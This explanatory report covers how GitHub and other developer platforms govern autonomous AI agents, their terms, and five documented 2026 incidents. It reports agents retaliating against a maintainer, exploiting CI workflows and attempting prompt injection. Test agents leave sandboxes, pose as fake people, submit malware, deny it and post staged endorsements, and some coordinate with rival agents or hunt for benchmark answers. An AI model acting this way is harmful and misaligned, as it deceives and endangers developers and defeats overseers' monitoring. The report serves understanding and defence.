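# How developer platforms detect and govern autonomous AI agents

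## What is an autonomous agent on a developer platform, and which rules apply to it?

Developer platforms are online services where people store, test, publish and run software. Code hosts store software projects and let people propose changes to them. The largest is GitHub, which Microsoft owns, and GitLab is a rival. Package registries such as npm distribute finished components, and cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud rent out computers by the minute. These companies designed their services for programmers and their simple scripts, but since 2025 AI agents have become heavy users too.

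An autonomous agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and accounts, without a person approving each step. Its operator is the person or organisation that sets it running and is responsible for it. Its model provider is the company, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, that runs the AI model behind it and can monitor or refuse the agent's requests. Earlier coding assistants suggested the next few lines of code and waited for the programmer to accept or ignore them. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of how far coding agents have spread on GitHub, distinguishes these assistants from tools such as Cursor, Claude Code and Codex, which can produce a complete proposed change from only a description of the task.

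Agents also differ from the bots that developers have used for years. GitHub's Dependabot, for example, only follows rules that somebody wrote, such as proposing an update when a component that a project relies on has a newer version. An agent chooses its own steps, so its operator cannot list in advance what it will do.

A model alone cannot do much on the internet. An agent needs an account to act through and a machine to run programs on, and most of its work is pointless unless other people see or use it. Developer platforms supply all of this, some of it for free. They could therefore be chokepoints, which are services that an activity depends on and cannot easily replace, so controlling them limits the activity.

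### One task, from instruction to merged change

Suppose a user reports that a small library for reading dates out of text fails on 29 February. The maintainer, a person with authority to accept changes to the project, gives an agent a one-line instruction to find the cause, fix it, add a test and open a pull request. This makes the maintainer the agent's operator as well.

The agent consists of a model and a program that calls it. The program sends the instruction and some of the project's files to the model provider. The model replies with an action, such as opening another file or running a command. The program carries out the action and sends back the result. This repeats, perhaps dozens of times, until the model's reply marks the work as finished. The model provider therefore receives the instruction, the code that the agent read and the outcome of each command, but it may not learn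 which account the work will later appear under.

The official copy of the library is kept on the code host in a repository, a set of files with their full history. The agent edits its own copy and records the changes as a commit, which also carries an author's name, an email address and a short description. The software that makes the commit fills in those fields, and Git, the version-control system that GitHub and GitLab use, does not check them against a real identity by default. The description may end with a commit trailer, a line that can name an AI tool as co-author.

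To push (upload) the commit, the agent presents an access token, a secret string that lets a program act with an account's permissions. A token may give access to one repository or to every repository the account can reach, depending on how the operator set it up. The code host can identify the token's account, the time it arrived, the network address it came from and the changes submitted, but it does not receive the instruction. The token is the same whether a person, a script or an agent sends it.

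The agent then opens a pull request, a proposed change that a maintainer accepts or rejects. On most projects, this starts a continuous integration (CI) service, which builds and tests code automatically; GitHub's own is GitHub Actions. The CI service starts a runner, typically a temporary machine that disappears when the job ends, copies the changed project onto it and runs the commands the project has listed, in this case its tests. The company that runs the CI service can see those commands, their printed output, how much processor time they use and where the runner connects. A runner will execute nearly anything in the files it receives, so an agent can use it as a general-purpose computer as well as for testing.

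While the tests run, the runner downloads other components from a package registry, which records little beyond an address and a list of downloads. When someone with a publishing token later uploads the corrected library as a new version, the registry has an account, a package name, a version number and the files. Every project that depends on the library may then pick up the new code at its next update.

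Between the tests and the release, the maintainer reads the change and merges it, which makes it part of the official copy. This is ordinarily the only step at which a person examines the work, and often only one person does. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) describes a dataset of agents' pull requests from May to July 2025, drawn from projects with at least 100 stars (bookmarks from users). In 78.9% of the pull requests, a single developer read the agent's code, made any necessary fixes and merged it. One person oversaw nearly nine in ten, counting those in which the reviewer left the code unchanged. When the operator and the maintainer are the same person, as in the example, nobody else has to look at the change. The dataset is more than a year old, and agents have taken on much more work since.

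If the library belongs to a running web service, a last step copies the new version onto machines in a cloud account. The cloud provider sees machines start, storage fill and commands arrive under the account's keys. It also has a paying customer's payment method on file. It does not see the bug report, the instruction or the pull request.

Knowledge of the task is thus spread across four or five companies, and only the operator has all of it. A company that supplies several of the parts knows more. If the agent is GitHub's own Copilot, GitHub receives the prompts, attached code and conversation history, which its terms define as "Input". Copilot is also taking on more of the chain. Constantin (2026), in *GitHub Universe*, reported that a new Copilot app runs agents' work across several repositories in parallel, in sessions that GitHub manages. A companion system, Copilot Fusion, decides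 which model or mix of models should handle each step of a task. Several models may therefore contribute to one pull request, which may make it impossible to attribute the work to a single AI.

### How much of the activity comes from agents

GitHub published its latest annual activity report, *Octoverse* (2026), on 28 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), GitHub counted 110 million pull requests in September 2026 that began with an agent's first draft. That is about 3.7 million a day and roughly six times the figure for March, which works out to about 18 million for that month. Between March and September, the agents' share of all pull requests rose from 17% to more than 40%. Developers and their tools pushed code to GitHub 17.9 billion times in the twelve months to 30 September, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined.

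GitHub said the acceleration began around June. It cited better models, wider use of agent tools and more agents running in the cloud, but didn't attribute the rise to any one of them.

The 40% figure counts only pull requests whose first draft came from an agent GitHub could detect, and GitHub calls it a floor (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*). It is a share of pull requests, not of lines of code, and does not measure how much a person later rewrote.

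Rough arithmetic on the published numbers suggests that GitHub may be missing many pull requests made by agents. If the 18 million pull requests with a detected agent in March were 17% of the total, about 90 million had no detected agent. In September, 110 million were a little over 40% of the total, which leaves up to 165 million without one. The number of apparently human pull requests therefore seems to have grown by well over half in six months. People may have opened that many more, perhaps with AI help that stopped short of a first draft, or much of the growth may have come from agents that left no mark GitHub could read. The totals alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

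GitHub has too much activity for people to check each action individually. According to Rojas, GitHub Actions ran 45.4 billion jobs in the year, or about 124 million a day. Agents' pull requests also tend to take slightly more work to check, since about 87% of them change more than one file, compared with 79% of those without detected agent involvement. Software will therefore have to do most of the enforcement of any rule GitHub sets for agents, and the great majority of the activity it checks will be ordinary.

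### Four cases

Most discussion of "AI agents on GitHub" runs together situations that call for different responses. Four are worth keeping apart.

- A **disclosed agent** carries a visible mark. Its account, its pull request or a commit trailer names the AI tool.
- An **undisclosed agent** carries none. Its work appears under an account that other users will take for a person's.
- An **agent directed to do harm** follows its instructions, and the instructions are the problem. Its operator wants spam, stolen computing time or a break-in.
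- An **agent that exceeds its instructions** has a legitimate task and takes steps that its operator neither asked for nor permitted. Suppose that the agent fixing the date library comes across a second access token in a settings file and uses it to alter somebody else's project.

Whether an agent is disclosed is separate from how it behaves, so a single agent can fall under two of these headings. For example, an agent that sends spam may be honestly labelled, and an undisclosed agent may only correct spelling mistakes. Agents often go undisclosed for ordinary reasons. Many developers commit an agent's work under their own names, as they would commit code that an editor helped them complete. Only some tools add a trailer by default, teams can switch it off, and some common ways of merging a pull request discard it.

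The measured rate of AI disclosure depends heavily on what one counts. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) cites an analysis of fifteen large open-source projects by Stephen O'Grady of the research firm RedMonk. O'Grady counted a commit if its author was a known agent or if a co-author trailer named a known AI tool, and found that under one percent of commits in the first half of 2026 qualified. The article uses four kinds of explicit signal instead of two, and covers 5,682 GitHub repositories that hold the most depended-upon packages of sixteen registries. It reports a rate of 4.13% for the same six months. The monthly rate rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026.

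*Agentic Much?* used the traces that agents leave to estimate that between 15.85% and 22.60% of 129,134 GitHub projects had adopted a coding agent.

These results are compatible with GitHub's 40% because the two counts cover different things. GitHub counted pull requests across public and private repositories, using whatever internal signals it has. The article on critical packages counted public declarations in commits to a few thousand heavily used projects, whose maintainers may be more cautious than most. Still, given the gap between 5% and 40%, public labels probably reveal only a small and unrepresentative part of agent activity.

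### What GitHub requires of accounts

GitHub's index of terms lists separate documents for its marketplace, events, sponsorship programme and developers of Copilot extensions, but autonomous agents fall under the general terms. The most important of these are the Terms of Service, the Acceptable Use Policies and the additional terms for particular products.

GitHub states in the Terms of Service that took effect on 27 April 2026 that "You must be a human to create an Account," and it prohibits accounts registered by bots or other automated methods. It does permit machine accounts, which an individual human sets up only for automated tasks. That person accepts the terms on the account's behalf, provides a valid email address and is responsible for what the account does. Several people may direct a machine account, but its owner is ultimately responsible for it. Each person may have one free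 personal account and one free machine account.

Responsibility extends beyond the person who signed up. GitHub defines a "User" to include anyone who "directs the use of the Account in the performance of its functions", which fits an agent's operator well. An account holder is responsible for all activity under the account, must promptly tell GitHub of any unauthorised use, and agrees to cover GitHub's costs if a third party brings a claim over that use.

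GitHub requires an email address from account holders. A real name is optional unless someone signs up on behalf of a company or pays for the account, in which case GitHub needs further details. GitHub's records may therefore identify the human responsible for the machine only by an email address.

Other clauses cover programs that use GitHub's application programming interface (API), through which software, including most agents, sends GitHub commands. GitHub can suspend an account's access to the API for making requests too frequently. GitHub alone decides what is excessive, but it says it will make a reasonable attempt to send a warning by email first. Users may not share tokens to get around the limits on requests per account.

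GitHub treats the contents of private repositories as confidential, but it reserves the right to access them for security purposes, to maintain the integrity of the service, and to scan, by software or by hand, for malware and other material that breaks its terms. An operator can therefore hide an agent's work from other users by keeping it private, but GitHub can still check it for prohibited content.

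### What GitHub forbids

The Acceptable Use Policies, as they stood in June 2026, apply to people and programs alike. GitHub does not mention AI agents in them. Four groups of prohibitions bear on agents most directly:

- **Bulk automation.** GitHub bans "automated excessive bulk activity", with spam as the leading example, and any automated use that places an undue burden on its servers. It gives no number at which activity becomes excessive.
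- **Fake accounts and fake popularity.** The ban covers "inauthentic interactions", including fake accounts, and automated starring or following, which makes a project look more popular than it is. It also covers paying for such activity with tokens, credits or gifts. A separate clause forbids impersonation and fraudulent misrepresentation of one's identity.
- **Mining.** Users may not mine cryptocurrency, a process that turns computing time directly into money.
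- **Attacks.** GitHub bars the use of its servers to disrupt any service, device or network or to gain unauthorised access to one. It also bars content that directly supports an attack or malware campaign already causing technical harm.

The rule on attack content deliberately covers only material that had no "dual-use" purpose before the abuse began, which allows security researchers to publish code that demonstrates a weakness. Bug bounty programmes, in which a company invites outsiders to attack its own systems and pays for what they find, are also exempt if the testing affects only that company. An agent that searches for software flaws can therefore be within the rules, even though its code may look much like an attacker's.

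GitHub (2026) adds terms that restrict how Actions runners may be used. These terms repeat the bans on mining and unauthorised access, and apply them even to self-hosted runners, which are machines that the user supplies and connects to GitHub. They also forbid reselling Actions as a service, and any activity that burdens the servers out of proportion to its benefit to users. GitHub has a good deal of discretion in applying this last test, under which a "low benefit Action could be ok if it's also low burden".

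On runners that GitHub hosts, users also may not run anything "unrelated to the production, testing, deployment, or publication" of the software project in the repository. This may be the most important limit for agents. It allows an agent to repair the date library on a hosted runner, but not to use the runner to answer email or research flats, even if those tasks are harmless. Because the limit depends on the purpose of the work, GitHub can enforce it without determining whether an AI is running the job, though it does have to determine what the job was for.

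GitHub reserves the right to monitor use of Actions to prevent such violations. It may respond by stopping jobs, restricting access to Actions, disabling the repositories involved or, in some cases, suspending or closing the account. Nearly identical terms govern Codespaces, GitHub's service for writing code on a rented machine through the browser.

These rules appear to have stayed the same through the second half of 2026, despite the sixfold rise in agents' pull requests. ConductAtlas (2026), an automated tracker of companies' terms, recorded one edit to the Terms of Service on 16 July, which removed some navigation text from the top of the page. Its summary page for GitHub, which covers four documents, dated the last change to 28 April, 178 days earlier, so its record runs to about 23 October. An automated tracker is weak evidence on its own, but GitHub also promises 30 days' notice of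 material changes, so an unannounced one is unlikely.

### Other platforms, other contracts

GitHub's terms apply only to GitHub. Even npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages and part of the same company, has its own terms. GitHub's additional product terms refer npm users to separate Terms of Use and to the registry's open-source terms for the rules on acceptable use. GitLab, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud each have their own contracts with customers. The agent that fixed the date library, published the new version and updated a web service was under at least four agreements within an hour, including the model provider's. The operator may have signed all of them, or an employer may have signed some and a colleague the rest.

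This means that breaking one company's terms does not automatically break another's, and no company's terms cover the whole task. GitHub's terms extend slightly beyond its own platform by prohibiting "using GitHub as a platform for propagating abuse on other platforms". To apply that clause, GitHub has to learn what happened elsewhere, usually from someone who was harmed.

### The four cases under GitHub's terms

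**The disclosed agent** is the easiest to classify. Its operator registers a machine account, supplies an email address, accepts the terms and is responsible for the result. The operator may instead run the agent under a personal account with a trailer on each commit, because GitHub permits machine accounts for automated work but doesn't require them.

Labeling pull requests with the tool that wrote them does not exempt them from spam rules, so a thousand unwanted ones are still spam. GitHub's limit of one free machine account does not restrict how many agents a person may run, since any number of agents can share an account. The number of accounts was a fair proxy for activity when each account had one bot behind it, but it is a poor proxy when one account can run many agent sessions in parallel.

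The largest gap in the rules concerns the **undisclosed agent**. Neither GitHub's Terms of Service nor its Acceptable Use Policies require an agent to identify itself or its operator to disclose it. A human must create the account, but this requirement does not cover who or what uses it afterwards. GitHub also says that only one person may use a login, but an agent is not a second person in the ordinary sense, and the clause seems intended to stop colleagues from sharing a password.

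A developer who commits an agent's work under a real name therefore breaks no rule, but remains responsible for the work. Individual projects can ask more of their contributors, and maintainers can turn away anyone who refuses.

The rules are harder to apply when an agent runs an account with an invented name and biography and chats with maintainers as if it were a volunteer. Such an account could be called "inauthentic", and it might also break the ban on misrepresenting one's identity. But GitHub's policies don't define "inauthentic", and their examples are mostly of spam and rigged popularity. GitHub also makes real names optional, so pseudonyms are normal among its human users. The misrepresentation clause requires fraud, and a false biography attached to a useful bug fix is at most a doubtful example. I read the policies as neither clearly allowing nor clearly banning a single account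 of this kind that a human registered and answers for. Ten free accounts under the same control plainly break the limit on the number of accounts, whatever they are used for.

**The agent directed to do harm** is the case the terms cover most clearly. They forbid mining, spam, fake stars, phishing and break-ins by name, whether the operator does them by hand or through a model. GitHub can close the account with or without notice. Finding the account is harder, since an operator who means harm has no reason to label it and may care little about losing it. If the agent keeps innocuous-looking code on GitHub but launches its attack from a rented server, the clause about attacks from GitHub's own servers does not apply. GitHub must then rely on its rule against content that supports an active campaign, which makes an allowance for dual use, or on its general requirement that users obey the law.

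**The agent that exceeds its instructions** is the case the drafters seem to have had least in mind. The ban on unauthorised access applies regardless of intent. When the agent in the example uses the token it found to alter another person's project, it uses GitHub's servers to gain unauthorised access, and the account holder is in breach without having wanted or known about it. The holder is also responsible for all activity under the account.

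Two clauses come close to addressing the problem. The first makes users of Copilot and GitHub's other AI features responsible for "reviewing, testing, and validating" the output before they use it. This works for code that a person can read before using, but much less well for actions, because an agent may change a repository before anyone can review the change. The clause also doesn't cover agents from other companies. The second clause requires users to report unauthorised use of their accounts. An operator who authorised an agent could reasonably wonder whether this applies when only a particular step went too far. The surrounding text is about passwords and account security, which suggests that GitHub was thinking of intruders.

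None of the three documents requires an operator to give an agent narrow permissions, keep a record of its actions or be able to stop it partway through. GitHub holds the operator fully responsible for an agent that overreaches, but leaves the precautions to the operator. It also has little means of distinguishing such an agent from one that an operator has sent to do damage, because the token, the account and the altered files would be the same in both cases. The instructions would differ, but unless the agent is GitHub's own, only the operator and the model provider have a copy of them.

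## What happened when agents misused these platforms, and who noticed?

Five incidents from 2026 are documented well enough to follow step by step. In February, an agent on GitHub published an attack on a maintainer who had rejected its code, and an account that described itself as an agent began breaking into the CI workflows of well-known projects. Three more came to light in July. In each, an organisation was testing how well AI models can hack, and the agents under test targeted people or companies that had nothing to do with the test.

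### MJ Rathbun and the matplotlib maintainer

The maintainers of Matplotlib, a popular Python charting library, label some small tasks "Good first issue", which usually marks them as practice for newcomers. In early February 2026 a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun, which blogged as MJ Rathbun, opened a pull request for one of these tasks, a minor speed improvement. Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer, reviewed and closed it. Willison (2026) pointed out in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the code was clearly AI-generated. The crab and lobster emoji on the account's profile also hinted at OpenClaw, open-source software that people use to run agents on their own machines.

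The agent replied on the pull request with a link to a blog post, dated 11 February, that named Shambaugh and accused him of gatekeeping. "Judge the code, not the coder," it wrote, and claimed that his prejudice was hurting matplotlib. GitHub provided both the agent's account and the free web hosting for the blog. The agent later posted an apology, but on 12 February Willison found it still active across several other projects and blogging about them.

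The agent sent this attack directly to its target, so nobody had to detect it. Identifying the agent's operator was harder. Shambaugh publicly asked the operator to get in touch, anonymously if they preferred, and the operator eventually did, without giving a name. GitHub's terms made the operator responsible for the account, but that was of little use to a maintainer who could see only a username.

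It is still unclear how much of this the agent did on its own. Willison thought an OpenClaw agent might well write such a post unprompted, but noted that an operator could just as easily have told it to. The operator's account isn't conclusive, since an anonymous person whose agent has embarrassed them has an obvious reason to play down their part. The account's hours of activity provide some further evidence, as do other traces that agents leave on a code host.

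Shambaugh called the episode an "autonomous influence operation against a supply chain gatekeeper". The phrase describes a real weakness, though it is grand for a dispute over a small speed improvement. Anyone who can wear a maintainer down can get code into the software. This agent was only trying to get a harmless change accepted, but five months later another agent put similar pressure on a maintainer to accept malware.

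### hackerbot-claw and the CI workflows

A workflow is a file that tells a CI service which commands to run and when. In some projects, workflows start automatically when a stranger opens a pull request and hold a token with permission to change the project. A stranger who can get their own commands into such a run can steal the token. Security researchers were familiar with this weakness long before 2026.

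The hackerbot-claw account appeared on GitHub on 20 February. Its profile described it as an "autonomous security research agent" running on Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, and asked for cryptocurrency donations. Sharma (2026) reports in *hackerbot-claw* that the account started scanning public repositories for weak workflows the next day and had attacked at least seven by 2 March, including Microsoft and Datadog projects. Sharma wrote the analysis for StepSecurity, which sells protection against this kind of attack, though much of the evidence comes from build logs.

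When an attack failed, the account tried again. It made six attempts in 18 hours on awesome-go, a software directory with more than 140,000 stars. The first four failed, and the last sent an outside server a token with write access.

The worst damage was at Trivy, a tool that thousands of organisations use to check their software for known flaws. On 28 February the attacker obtained a token through one of Trivy's workflows. Nineteen minutes later, a commit under hackerbot-claw's name defaced the project's front page. Aqua Security, which runs Trivy, said the stolen token was also used to make the repository private, delete years of releases and publish a suspicious add-on for a code editor.

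One attempt failed because another AI detected it. The ambient-code project used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to review pull requests. The attacker rewrote a file of project instructions that Claude Code would read, to make it commit unauthorised changes and post a false approval. This is a prompt injection, which is text planted where an AI tool will read it and may take it for an instruction. Claude Code identified the attack in both pull requests where the attacker tried it, and warned the maintainers. The second review took 89 seconds and cost 39 cents. The project had also denied Claude Code permission to alter files, so the attack would probably have failed even if Claude Code had followed the planted instructions.

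The safest figure for the number of compromised projects is three, which both Sharma and Cohen (2026), in *Hackerbot-Claw*, confirmed. Sharma's article gives totals of four, five and six in different places, and its detailed findings explain the range. Sharma confirmed from logs that the attacker's code ran in three projects, and took long unexplained pauses as a sign that it ran in two more. In a sixth, the attack started but failed on an encoding error. Cohen also counted 14 pull requests over about 37 hours of active operations.

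Some targets noticed the attacks themselves. Datadog's maintainers made emergency fixes within nine hours of the attack on their project. Adnan Khan, a researcher specialising in GitHub Actions security, alerted the wider community. Thierry Abaléa of Shipfox then checked which of the targeted workflows were still vulnerable and told their maintainers. Sharma's article appeared on 1 March.

GitHub had still not removed the account when it attacked its seventh target on 2 March, nine days after the scanning began and a day after a detailed public report. GitHub removed it at some later point, according to Briefly's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects*, a repost of news coverage.

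The evidence that hackerbot-claw was an agent comes largely from its own profile and activity log. Cohen called it "autonomous or semi-autonomous". A person with ordinary scanning tools could have written the same profile to get attention or donations. If the profile was accurate, somebody directed an agent to break into other people's projects and disclosed that it was an agent, and GitHub doesn't seem to have responded any faster because of the disclosure.

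### The AISI test in July

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what advanced AI models can do. In late July it was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for hacking exercises. Each agent had to break into the network and retrieve a hidden piece of data.

AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, covers 122 runs by seven models. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, spread over 10 runs. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of them in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in 44 runs. Most of the 19 actions were parts of one long effort by one agent, so they are not independent.

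The conditions made misbehaviour more likely than it would be in ordinary use:

- AISI gave the agents open internet access on purpose, so that they could download tools and work as a skilled human attacker would.
- It switched off the model providers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests.
- Nothing watched the agents' actions as they happened. AISI had only its general security monitoring.
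- The instructions named the networks that were in and out of bounds, but according to Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* they neither explained how to use the public internet nor ruled out deceiving people.
- Some of the instructions were wrong. As SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* explains, AISI gave some agents on the harder range the text meant for the easier one. This put the intended way in off limits, so an agent that obeyed the text could not succeed.

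AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, but it saw the same behaviour in some runs with correct instructions. The agents left AISI's sandbox (the sealed environment that separates them from its other systems) through a connection that AISI had opened for them, rather than by breaking out.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 found no route into the simulated network and searched GitHub for words from the exercise's fictional setting. It found a project with one of those words in its name, which led it to a developer whose public email address used a domain that also appeared in the exercise's records. The agent treated these coincidences as proof that the developer's projects were part of the exercise.

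The agent used an account called miraholt31 to offer a bug fix containing hidden malware to one of the projects, a network scanner called myNetwork. In a second project, it planted a prompt injection aimed at the developer's AI coding tool. It also emailed two developers under invented names, and some of the messages included malicious files.

Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, came across the pull request by chance while looking for projects he could improve to strengthen his résumé. He posted a public warning that the change contained malware. The agent denied this, rewrote the pull request's history to remove the evidence, and later claimed that the suspicious code was left over from private testing. A second account, supposedly belonging to a German engineer named Lena Brandt, then posted that she had checked the change herself. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) reproduces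 a summary of the agent's reasoning, in which it planned to post the endorsement a few minutes after its own reply so that the two would look independent.

Demir told Reuters, in a story carried by Carrier Management (2026), that the replies made him wonder whether he was accusing an innocent person. He ran the code in an isolated container and examined it with help from Anthropic's Claude chatbot, and both supported his first judgement. During one test, the agent briefly gained control of the container and looked for GitHub passwords or tokens, but found none. The project's developer rejected the change "for security reasons". Demir believed he had caught a human hacker until AISI contacted him.

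Another Mythos 5 run was much noisier. According to Chaos Labs, it created 145 repositories and four GitHub organisations, and code from those repositories ran in at least 53 containers belonging to Dependabot, GitHub's update tool. Dependabot isolates those containers because they are meant to run untrusted code. The agent also left an access token in a public note. AISI had meant to keep its runs separate, but agents in other runs, including GPT-5.6 Sol, found the token, took over the account and used one of its repositories as a message board. Models from two rival companies now appeared to GitHub as one user. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* describes a notice in which one agent asked the others to share any solutions and not to use up the account's request limit.

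AISI discovered this on the morning of 28 July, when its monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the run within minutes, found the malicious pull request, and stopped every run within an hour of the alert, which AISI reports as its containment time. But the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, so the agents had roughly three days on the live internet before AISI knew. AISI then reviewed all 212,840 messages from the 122 runs and began scanning about 40,000 older test samples for similar behaviour.

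### Whether GitHub noticed before AISI told it

GitHub almost certainly caught one of the agents' accounts on its own. SC Media reports that GitHub suspended an agent's account because of its malicious repositories, and that the agent appealed. According to Socket's *UK Cyber Test*, the agent posed as a human in the appeal. Neither source gives the time of the suspension, but the agent could appeal only while its run was still going, and AISI stopped every run within an hour of first learning that anything was wrong. AISI informed GitHub the following week, before publishing its report. The suspension must have come first, unless AISI contacted GitHub within that first hour and GitHub acted at once.

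The trigger for the suspension is not public. It could have been an automatic limit on bulk activity, a malware scan or a complaint from another user. Nothing suggests that GitHub realised an AI was behind the account or connected it with the accounts in the myNetwork dispute. GitHub told Reuters that it suspended the fake personas in that dispute under its policies on deceptive behaviour and hacking, but Reuters gave no date. Both accounts kept posting while Demir argued with them, so GitHub had not yet suspended them at that point.

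GitHub appears to have stopped an account that produced malicious repositories, while a student stopped one that produced a single plausible pull request. Platforms may be better at detecting high-volume abuse than a single convincing deception, but two examples are far too few to establish that.

The suspension also failed to alert anyone who could have shut the agent down. The agents had registered the accounts themselves, in breach of GitHub's terms, and had set up their own email addresses. Any warning GitHub sent to those addresses would have gone to the agent. AISI, the operator, would have seen it only in the agent's logs, which it wasn't reading yet.

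After AISI contacted GitHub, GitHub confirmed that the agents had broken its terms. The two organisations removed what the agents had left behind and notified the users the agents had dealt with.

### Why the agent kept attacking strangers

In August, AISI could not tell whether Mythos 5 had understood that its targets were real. It returned to the question in October with a set of experiments, which *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes. The researchers worked closely with Anthropic, which also published its own analysis.

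During a long task, the program that runs an agent periodically replaces the full history with a summary, and the model continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious code and added as many as 16 pieces of information, each suggesting or stating that the developer was a real person with no link to the exercise. They then let the model continue while another AI system simulated the internet so that nobody could be harmed. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would hurt a real person.

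With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was harmful and out of bounds, but it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Five of the other six models compared also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people.

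Järviniemi and colleagues also asked Mythos 5 whether the developer was real and classified the bad arguments in its answers. In 90% of answers, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding tool as a sign that the developer had been invented for the exercise. In 83% it cited a profile that mentioned such tools, and in 45% it cited pull requests that the developer had opened and merged within about a minute. All three are normal for a small project whose owner uses AI. An agent that reasons this way could mistake many real projects on GitHub for part of an exercise.

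The errors always favoured continuing the attack, and less capable Anthropic models made fewer of them. The researchers therefore call the pattern "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded the model for reaching conclusions that let it finish its task. They had little direct evidence about the training, and they relied heavily on the model's written reasoning and answers, which may not reflect what drove its behaviour.

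A larger experiment tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four ranged from 0% to 1%. These rates are hard to generalize to the real world. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results it received were fabricated. The newer Anthropic models, which did best, often suspected an alignment test and may have behaved well for that reason.

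The models also differed in why they stopped. Most of those that held back mainly reasoned that the attack would be harmful or out of scope. When Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stopped, it was mainly because of a practical obstacle. In one run, Mythos 5 gave up after it could neither get an email account nor pass the check for opening a GitHub account. The obstacles were simulated too, but the result suggests that a platform's sign-up checks can stop some attacks that a model's training does not.

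### Hugging Face and PyPI

In early July, during an internal OpenAI test of its models' hacking abilities, the agents got around the limits of their sandbox and reached the internet. They were looking for answers to the test, a benchmark called ExploitGym, in datasets on Hugging Face, the main site where developers share AI models and datasets (Fortune, 2026). METR (2026) and Redwood Research (2026), two nonprofits that study AI risk, investigated and found that the agents had coordinated the break-in over several days on an unauthorised message board.

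The AI Incident Database dates the agents' preparations and attack to 9–13 July. Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that it had detected the intrusion earlier that week and analysed it largely with its own AI. The intruders had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered the public models or datasets. It had already concluded that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but the public did not learn whose it was until 21 July, when OpenAI announced that the activity came from its models. OpenAI later reported that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe.

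The other incident involved PyPI, the registry from which most Python software is installed. Anthropic had given Claude Mythos 5, with its cyber safeguards off, an exercise much like AISI's on a system built by an outside partner. According to its instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. After several failed attempts to get an email address, the model obtained one, registered with PyPI and published three versions of a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed it. The model then used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.

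Anthropic found the upload by searching about 141,000 old transcripts for signs of internet access, and disclosed it on 30 July along with two other incidents. The search missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found in August. Anthropic runs these exercises before it releases a model, and Mythos 5 came out in June, so the malicious package had probably been published weeks before anyone at the company knew.

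In July, Anthropic said the model appeared to have attacked real targets because it mistook them for simulated ones. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September, after finding that the model's reasoning had dismissed strong evidence that it was on the real internet. When Anthropic ran its new after-the-fact monitoring software on the transcript, the software missed the attack because it relied on the model's false written reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Anthropic's newer live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught the attack reliably.

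### Who noticed first

The GitHub incidents were first reported mostly by outsiders who had read the code, such as Khan and Demir. AISI, which was running the agents itself, found out from traffic on its own network. Hugging Face is the only platform known to have reported an incident itself, and it was also the victim. It could inspect its own servers, and it had more reason to do so than a code host has to examine one pull request among millions.

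These five cases are not a fair sample of agent misuse. The agent told Shambaugh about the attack on him, and hackerbot-claw advertised itself. AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic had records of what their agents did and the resources to search those records. An operator who keeps no logs, or who wants the harm done, will not publish an incident report. If such an operator's agent did not announce itself, it could have done the same things in 2026 without appearing in any public account.

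The sample is also biased against the platforms. GitHub does not normally announce account closures, and outsiders know about the July suspension only because AISI had information from the agent's side. GitHub may have stopped many other agents in the same way. The fact that there are few public cases in which a code host noticed first is therefore weak evidence that code hosts rarely do.

The cases also don't show how often agents misbehave. Nine bad runs out of 43 is a high rate, but it comes from one model doing a hacking exercise with its safeguards off. Anthropic eventually searched about 481 million transcripts and found only its four known incidents at that level of severity, but many of those transcripts bear little resemblance to an agent working on GitHub.

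A handful of cases show that agents can open their own GitHub accounts, pass as people in an argument with a careful reader, and keep up an attack for days without the platform or the operator stopping it. In the AISI test, GitHub could see the accounts and AISI had the logs, but neither connected the two until an alert about network traffic led AISI to look.

The table counts each delay from the first known harmful act to the first known sign that somebody had noticed.

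| Incident | First known to notice | Delay | What the platform did |
|---|---|---|---|
| MJ Rathbun | Shambaugh, the maintainer it attacked | Almost none, since the agent sent him the post | The account was still active on 12 February |
| hackerbot-claw | Some of the targets, and outside researchers | Hours at Datadog; up to eight days before a detailed public report | GitHub removed the account on or after 2 March |
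| AISI test, malicious pull request | Demir, a passing student | At most about a day and a half | GitHub suspended the fake accounts, date unknown |
| AISI test, malicious repositories | Apparently GitHub | At most about three days | GitHub suspended the account, and the agent appealed |
| AISI test as a whole | AISI's security monitoring | About three days | GitHub helped to remove what was left and notified users |
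| Hugging Face intrusion | Hugging Face | At most a week | Hugging Face investigated and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July |
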